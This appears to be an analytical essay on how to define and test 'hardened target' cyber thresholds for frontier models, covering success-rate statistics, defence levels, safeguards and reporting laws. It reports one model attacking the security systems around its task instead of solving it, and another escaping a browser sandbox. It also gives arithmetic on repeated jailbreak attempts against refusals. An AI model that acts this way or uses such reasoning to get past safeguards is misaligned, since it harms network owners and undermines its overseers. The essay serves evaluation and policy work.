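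AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a threat-modelled network, meaning that its designers had worked out how someone might attack it, and reports that its security design had been reviewed. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with the review, has no stake in OpenAI's rating. This is evidence about how AISI built the network, but it doesn't show how long the network would hold out against skilled people. The finished range also had faults, including missing updates and disabled protections, that weakened it in ways a design review wouldn't show. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the best published evidence that the network could resist a capable attacker.

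Irregular's tests are the main evidence against the rating. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware in the FrontierCyber test suite, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had graded the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

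Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but there were only seven Elite challenges. If they were a random sample of similar targets and the model tried each one once, its true success rate could still be as high as 41%.

The grades also don't work well as defence levels. They reflect expected difficulty, which, like task length, doesn't measure protection. Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate barely changed until the Elite grade.

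OpenAI and Irregular may have used "hardened" for different configurations. In one of Irregular's browser challenges, which Irregular didn't count as fully hardened, Astra exploited a flaw with the browser's sandbox switched off, so the exploit alone wouldn't have taken over an ordinary browser. OpenAI's target was stronger in that respect because its sandbox was on, and the model escaped it. The published descriptions don't give enough detail to tell whether OpenAI's target was as strong as Irregular's Elite targets.

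The exploit criterion also requires success against "many" systems. OpenAI's expert-led tests covered two, but Irregular's findings add database software and mobile devices. The attack criterion doesn't specify a number, so AISI's evidence fits it more easily. On balance the rating seems reasonable, especially since it made OpenAI delay and restrict its own product. A company has a stronger incentive to rate a model too low than too high, although a reputation for powerful models can also help sales.

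### Turning a clause into a test

The attack criterion doesn't specify how often the model must succeed, or with what resources. A tester could make it measurable by fixing four things. This is one possible version, based on AISI's results:

- **Defence level:** the Zero Energy network, exactly as AISI ran it.
- **Attacker budget:** a general goal, no login credentials, no internet access, no human help, and as much time and as many tokens as AISI allowed.
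- **Success rate:** at least 50% of runs.
- **Confidence:** the whole 95% confidence interval must be above the required rate for the model to count as having crossed the threshold, and below it for the model to count as not having crossed.

Testers would also need to read the records of successful runs to check that the strategy was novel. A network without a planted route makes a novel strategy more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

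GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so it crosses this threshold. GPT-6 Astra also crosses it, with 11 successes in 11 completed runs and an interval from 72% to 100%. The next table shows how the verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra changes with the conditions.

| Change to the test | Successes | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | Crossed |
| Required success rate of 80% | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | Undecided |
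| Required rate of 80%, with an 80% interval | 12 of 12 | 83–100% | Crossed |
| Time limit of 15.4 hours | 6 of 12 | 21–79% | Undecided |
| Time limit of 5 hours | 0 of 12 | 0–26% | Not crossed |
| A security team that responds | Not tested | – | Unknown |

The first five rows use the same model and runs, so a developer that chose the conditions after seeing the results could get almost any verdict it wanted.

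The security team could matter as much as the time limit. If GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in times were exponentially distributed, its median of 15.4 hours would imply an average of about 22 hours. In a simple race against a defender who needed 24 hours on average to find and remove it, the model would win about 52% of the time, compared with about 31% against a defender who needed 10 hours. The term "hardened target" doesn't specify whether anyone is watching, which in this example determines whether the success rate is above or below one half.

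#### Who has to prove what

A policy also has to specify what happens when the result is inconclusive. Suppose the developer must add safeguards only if the test proves that the model has crossed the 50% threshold. Five successes in five runs give an interval that starts at 48%, so a developer that stopped after five runs would never have to add them.

If the developer has to act unless the test proves that the model is below the threshold, the incentive is reversed, and the developer has a reason to do more runs. Five runs without a success wouldn't be enough, because the interval would extend to 52%, above the threshold, but a sixth would bring the upper end down to 46%, which is below it. OpenAI's August announcement that it couldn't rule out the Critical level used this more cautious standard.

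A success rate of 50% may also be too high for a threshold about severe harm, because 5% may be enough for attackers who can keep trying after many failures. To rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, testers would need 72 runs with no successes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, this would cost about $12,000, a small sum for a company that trains such models, although failed runs often last longer and cost more.

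### Should the defence levels rise as defenders improve?

A fixed level of defence, such as a frozen AI defender, allows models to be compared over several years and makes a developer's promise harder to weaken. If "hardened" means whatever good defenders do at the time, a model can become much more capable and still never cross the threshold. Each time a model came close, the developer could also argue that standards of defence had just risen.

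However, a fixed target becomes less realistic as defences improve. The Frontier Model Forum points out that capabilities considered advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. Astra wrote reports and repairs for the flaws it found in OpenAI's tests, which could make later versions of the same products harder to attack. A threshold based on the old versions might then keep useful tools from defenders while no longer preventing much harm.

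Fixed tests also leak into training data. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with recent flaws because it suspected this had happened. A network that stays the same for years could become easier for models simply because they have learned about it.

Organisations improve their defences at different speeds. Suppose a model breaks into 60% of networks that follow 2026 best practice and 20% of those that follow 2027 best practice. If only 30% of organisations have upgraded to the 2027 standard and the rest still follow the 2026 one, the model would break into 48% of all networks on average. A threshold based only on the 2027 standard would use the 20% figure, which leaves out the higher risk to organisations that haven't upgraded.

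Some existing thresholds rise as defences improve, without any change in wording. A "fully patched" network, in Meta's phrase, gets new patches every month, whereas a requirement for multi-factor authentication stays the same until someone rewrites it. Meta's threshold for finding zero-days before defenders do also gets harder to cross as defenders get faster.

The best arrangement is probably to date each level, keep old levels unchanged and add new ones. A policy could then name the level that triggers safeguards, such as "hardened network, 2026 version". A developer that wanted to move the trigger to a harder level would have to say so publicly and report the model's results on both levels. It should also show that organisations outside the technology industry have adopted the stronger defences.

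### The bare model or the deployed system

Showing what a member of the public could do with the released product requires a curve for the deployed system, because tests with the safeguards off, such as AISI's, don't measure this. Developers also need credit for good safeguards. If only the model without safeguards counted, a company that had made misuse very difficult would look no safer than one that had done nothing.

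The argument for testing the bare model is that safeguards that work now can fail later, leaving its underlying ability in place. Users find jailbreaks, and a thief who stole the weights could remove the filters. The developer's own staff may also use the model with fewer restrictions.

How much the safeguards protect also depends on the attacker's budget. In one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker needs to get past Astra's refusals only once, and the model would then break into a given network half the time. With one try, the attacker's chance of breaking in is about 4%. With ten independent tries, the chance of getting past the refusals rises to 59%, and the chance of breaking in to about 30%.

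These figures don't estimate the actual risk, because real attacks need many requests and OpenAI has other safeguards that can detect or ban someone who keeps trying. But the figures show that a curve for the deployed system needs two budgets, one for getting round the safeguards and one for attacking the target. OpenAI already measures part of this. In one test in its GPT-6 Astra system card, an automated attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The card reports the pass rate for different numbers of attempts.

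Trusted access is a third case. OpenAI says its published Astra results on recent browser flaws reflect the access that approved Daybreak users get, not the ordinary product. A stolen Daybreak account could therefore be much more useful to an attacker than a public one, and OpenAI plans for compromised accounts.

None of these curves measures how likely a model is to attack something without being told to. To test that, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra is the more capable attacker, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to misbehave, and developers need to measure both how capable a model is and how likely it is to misbehave.

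Testing the bare model is the better way to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold, because the threshold is meant to determine whether safeguards are needed. If safeguards could keep a model below the threshold, the policy might no longer require the developer to maintain them. The curve for the deployed system is then useful for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

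### Does a yes-or-no decision need a curve?

If testers need only to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, they need its success rate at just one defence level and could spend their whole budget there. With money for 60 runs, they would get a much more precise estimate by making all of them at that level than by making 12 at each of five levels. Testing at a single level also leaves less room for argument, because a developer with five results could emphasise whichever one supported the verdict it preferred.

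Testing only at the threshold gives little warning. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, succeeded in all of its completed runs. A developer that saw only Sol's result wouldn't have known whether the next model was likely to cross the threshold. Tests on versions of the same network with weaker defences might have shown how close Sol was to succeeding. Early warning matters most for levels like OpenAI's Critical, which requires protections during development, before anyone can test the finished model.

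Many policies also have more than one level. Microsoft's has four, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI's has two. Where two levels differ mainly in how well the target is defended, one set of tests could cover both. Readers who disagree with a company's definition of "hardened" could also use results at several defence levels to judge whether a model reaches the threshold under their own definition.

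A reasonable compromise is for testers to choose the threshold defence level, budget, success rate and confidence in advance, then do most runs at that level and a few at weaker levels as a warning. They would test stronger levels only after a model had crossed the threshold, to find out which defences still stop it.

### What the law requires developers to report

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that developers must assess. They must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and send the EU's AI Office a report on how they evaluated the model and what they found. The Code does not specifically require developers to state the defences on a test target, but an official could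 reasonably ask for them, since a tier that mentions "hardened targets" seems unmeasurable without that information.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

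The cyber part of that definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It doesn't clearly cover a model that helps a human hacker, which the uplift thresholds at Amazon and Microsoft address. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline.

Neither state's law requires developers to report the defence level, the attacker's budget or the number of runs in a cyber test. California also allows developers to remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A developer could therefore satisfy these laws by reporting that its model failed against "hardened targets", without saying what protected them or how long the model had to try.
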